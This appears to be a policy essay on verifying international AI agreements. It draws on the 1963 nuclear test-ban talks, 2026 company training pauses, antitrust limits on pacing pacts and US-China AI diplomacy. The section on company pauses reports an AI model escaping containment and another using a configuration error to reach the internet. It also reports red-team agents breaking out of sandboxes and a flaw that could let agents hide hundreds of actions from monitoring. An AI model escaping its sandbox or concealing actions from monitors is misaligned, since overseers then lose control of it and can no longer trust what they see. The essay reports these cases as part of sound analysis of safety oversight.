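An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier developers. It is less certain that the two would jointly coerce anyone else. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, France and China refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. President Kennedy had told his envoy to find out whether the Soviets would act with him against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. France and China could build their own bombs, but countries outside an AI agreement would be in a weaker position because they would have to buy frontier chips, or the machines to make them, from a handful of suppliers.

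Some of those suppliers are in the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, so a coalition without either superpower would have some power over both. Forming one would be risky, since all three rely on American protection. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, recommend the treaty on cluster munitions as a model for a coalition that doesn't wait for the great powers. Its founders agreed on the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline and let a vote override any single state's objection, and 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons since. Wan and her colleagues argue that using them now damages a state's reputation. That helps when the aim is to make a weapon rarer, but it would not be enough if one forbidden model could cause a catastrophe.

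### Three inspections or seven

The talks that led to the 1963 treaty began as an attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but they could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It first asked for 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. By February 1963 it had reduced its request to seven, according to a chronology in TIME, and Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

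Khrushchev's offers moved between zero and three inspections. One of them rested on a misunderstanding. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets came away from two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, believing that the American negotiator would accept two to four inspections, while he insisted that he had said eight to ten.

The American request for 20 visits implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If ten of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, seven visits would have had a 53% chance of finding at least one test, and three visits a 27% chance. Inspectors who picked the most suspicious tremors would have done better. Seismologists could improve such estimates, but they could not say whether 53% was enough. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson argued that the difference between three and seven could not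 matter much to either country, and that a deadlock over it would mean the negotiators were not sincere. Daley concludes, more mildly, that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the United States ran a greater risk without a test-ban treaty than with one. The same comparison is right for AI. An agreement under which one secret training run in five goes undetected may be much safer than a race with no limits. But McNamara could not persuade the military chiefs, who wanted to keep testing, or the conservative senators, who had long demanded an ironclad system of inspection.

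In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow two or three inspections under a nuclear test ban, according to a telegram from the American envoy quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Within days the negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which needed no inspectors. The treaty ended the fallout from the superpowers' tests, but they moved their testing underground and went on developing weapons. An AI treaty that covered only what satellites can see could similarly lead developers to put their effort into smaller training runs and better methods.

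### When inspectors learn too much

A state has to open its facilities to prove that it is complying, and what it reveals may help a rival in an arms race or a war. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Khrushchev had this worry, later writing that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

Daley thinks AI makes this worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, an inspector may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same facts could reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Even a series of bare certificates might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The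 rival country can store the certificates and analyse them years later with better AI.

He argues that this creates a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can speed up the loop, because tools that detect more breaches usually also reveal more secrets.

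Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring to establish compliance while revealing little else, with a record that lets the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. He admits that researchers have so far shown how to measure and reduce such leaks only in six narrow tasks, and not against a hostile government. Limiting what monitoring reveals also conflicts with detecting violations quickly. One certificate a year would reveal very little, but a developer could finish a 100-day run before it arrived. Weekly certificates would arrive in time but would show when the machines were down and when the laboratory was busy. A state could reduce the leak by certifying only that a site was below the limit, and the flexHEG chips that Petrie and colleagues propose could do roughly that. The rival could still combine the certificates with satellite pictures and job advertisements.

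He also proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test the claims about evasion and publish how likely each trick is to work, so that opponents could not keep inventing new doubts. The test-ban talks give some reason for scepticism. In 1958 a conference of Western and Soviet experts agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Within months, new American data suggested that the experts had been too optimistic, and the talks stalled over this. Burr and Montford note that the data turned out to be misleading, but by then critics had worked out elaborate theories of evasion. A panel might have corrected the error sooner, but it could not have made the senators accept that 10% of tests would go undetected.

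Finally, Daley wants engineers from both countries to test monitoring systems together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists took two decades to do this for a later test-ban treaty. AI changes too fast for that, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. This seems the most useful of his proposals, because it needs no treaty and hardly any trust. He claims only that his proposals would slow the loop.

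### How long companies have stopped

AI companies stopped some of their own training several times in 2026, which at least shows that they can. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work after the escape that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

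OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the pause covered the company's own use of its most capable models as well as their training. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and they found previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

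An 11-day pause uses up about 6% of a six-month lead over a competitor, while a year's halt would use up twice the whole lead. This helps explain why companies have managed the shorter pause but not the longer one. Each pause also ended once engineers had repaired whatever had gone wrong. A limit on capability has no such natural end, so rivals would overtake a company that kept to one and keep pulling ahead for as long as the limit lasted.

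OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses during a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October. The pauses are good evidence that a government could order a training run to stop without wrecking the company, but they provide little evidence about whether companies would obey a limit that made them lose their competitive position.

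### Agreements between competitors

If every company stopped at once, none would fall behind. Dario Amodei proposed something close to this on 12 September, two months after the employees' statement on pacing, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day. His proposal had three steps. First, each company would admit independent evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common limits. For instance, they might promise to pause development of any model that could break into software on its own until it passed certain safety tests, or they might cap training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, governments, including China's, would join, and there would be international inspections.

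An agreement between AI companies to pace development may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but if competitors simply agree to restrict output, courts condemn the agreement without considering their reasons. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as this kind of restriction, and that safety arguments would then be unlikely to justify it. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but that arrangement would not prevent them from racing.

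Four consumers filed the first lawsuit within eight days, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow down AI, Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They based the complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

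Companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, suspects that they want to keep smaller rivals out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Other officials, past and present, think companies can already cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. The article also cites a 2014 policy that lets competitors share technical information about cyber threats, but says the policy doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of development. So OpenAI can probably warn Anthropic about a flaw in its sandbox,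 but it would be unwise to promise Anthropic that it will stop training.

None of this prevents a government from setting the limit itself. A company that obeys a statute has not agreed on anything with its rivals, and it knows that they face the same penalties. The antitrust problem is therefore an argument for a law over a pact, and companies that sincerely want to slow down have a good reason to ask for one. (Companies that want to burden smaller rivals would ask for it too, so Ferguson's suspicion doesn't go away.)

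The Trump administration has preferred a voluntary agreement, the White House accord, which the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these limits training. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An honest auditor might make a breach public, but the company would then risk only its reputation and the president's displeasure.

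### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. When Xi Jinping visited the White House that month, he asked for safeguards and Trump resisted. The two governments still agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

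US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and Chinese presidents would take the dialogue further at their meeting in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. Neither government seems to have publicised any separate session of the dialogue between officials that month.

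Trump's position changed within a day. At the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, in a speech quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when they would be negotiated. Bessent said the same day that American companies had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

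China's statements are more favourable to cooperation but no more specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi also promotes open-source AI to developing countries, which would be hard to combine with a limit meant to stop powerful weights from spreading. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that his government rejects the American chip controls as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". A country with fewer chips has an interest in asking the leading country to share and slow down, so these statements don't show whether China would accept a ceiling on its own training, and no American president has tested this by offering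 one.

The one concrete understanding from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% provided for no oversight, so an unmonitored promise is not unusual. Their count doesn't show how often states broke such treaties. Wan and colleagues also found that states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

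The incident channel may matter more than it seems to. It resembles the bargain Daley has in mind, in which rivals keep developing AI but warn each other of surprises. Neither side has to give up anything it values, and officials who use the channel for small incidents may learn whether the other side tells the truth. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether rules on use escape the problem

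A law against biased lending protects borrowers in Ohio whether or not China has a similar one. Most rules for deployers likewise give most of their benefit to the country that adopts them, and they require no treaty, foreign inspectors or trust in a rival. This is an advantage over a limit on training, which may protect nobody if another country trains a dangerous model.

States compete over rules on deploying and using AI, because companies can threaten to invest where the law is lax. Colorado weakened its AI law under pressure from industry and then from the federal government. But a bank has to follow the law wherever its customers live, so a state with a large market can insist on its rules, usually risking at most that some products arrive late or not at all. Developers and data centres can move more easily. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build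 data centres abroad, according to KJZZ. If he carried this out, more of the world's chips would be subject to American law and fewer to other governments' laws.

Regulating the use of AI also depends on other governments when harm crosses borders. If a country tolerates hackers who attack foreigners, the victims' governments can outlaw misuse but will seldom get anyone extradited. They then need an agreement with that country's government, which has the same temptation to cheat as a government that has promised to limit training. Victims can also repair their own software without anyone else's consent.

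The Shenzhen understanding is itself a rule about use, and it would be harder to verify than a limit on training. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much a human has to do. Wan and colleagues describe an American missile strike on 28 February 2026 that destroyed a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed 168 people, according to Iranian authorities. According to a press investigation they cite, an AI targeting system had probably relied on old data that listed the school as a military compound, and the people in charge deferred to the system. Humans were involved in that decision, so a rule that required only their involvement would have permitted it. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but would need the targeting software and the records of the strike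 to find out whether an officer had really made a decision, and no army is likely to show those to a rival.
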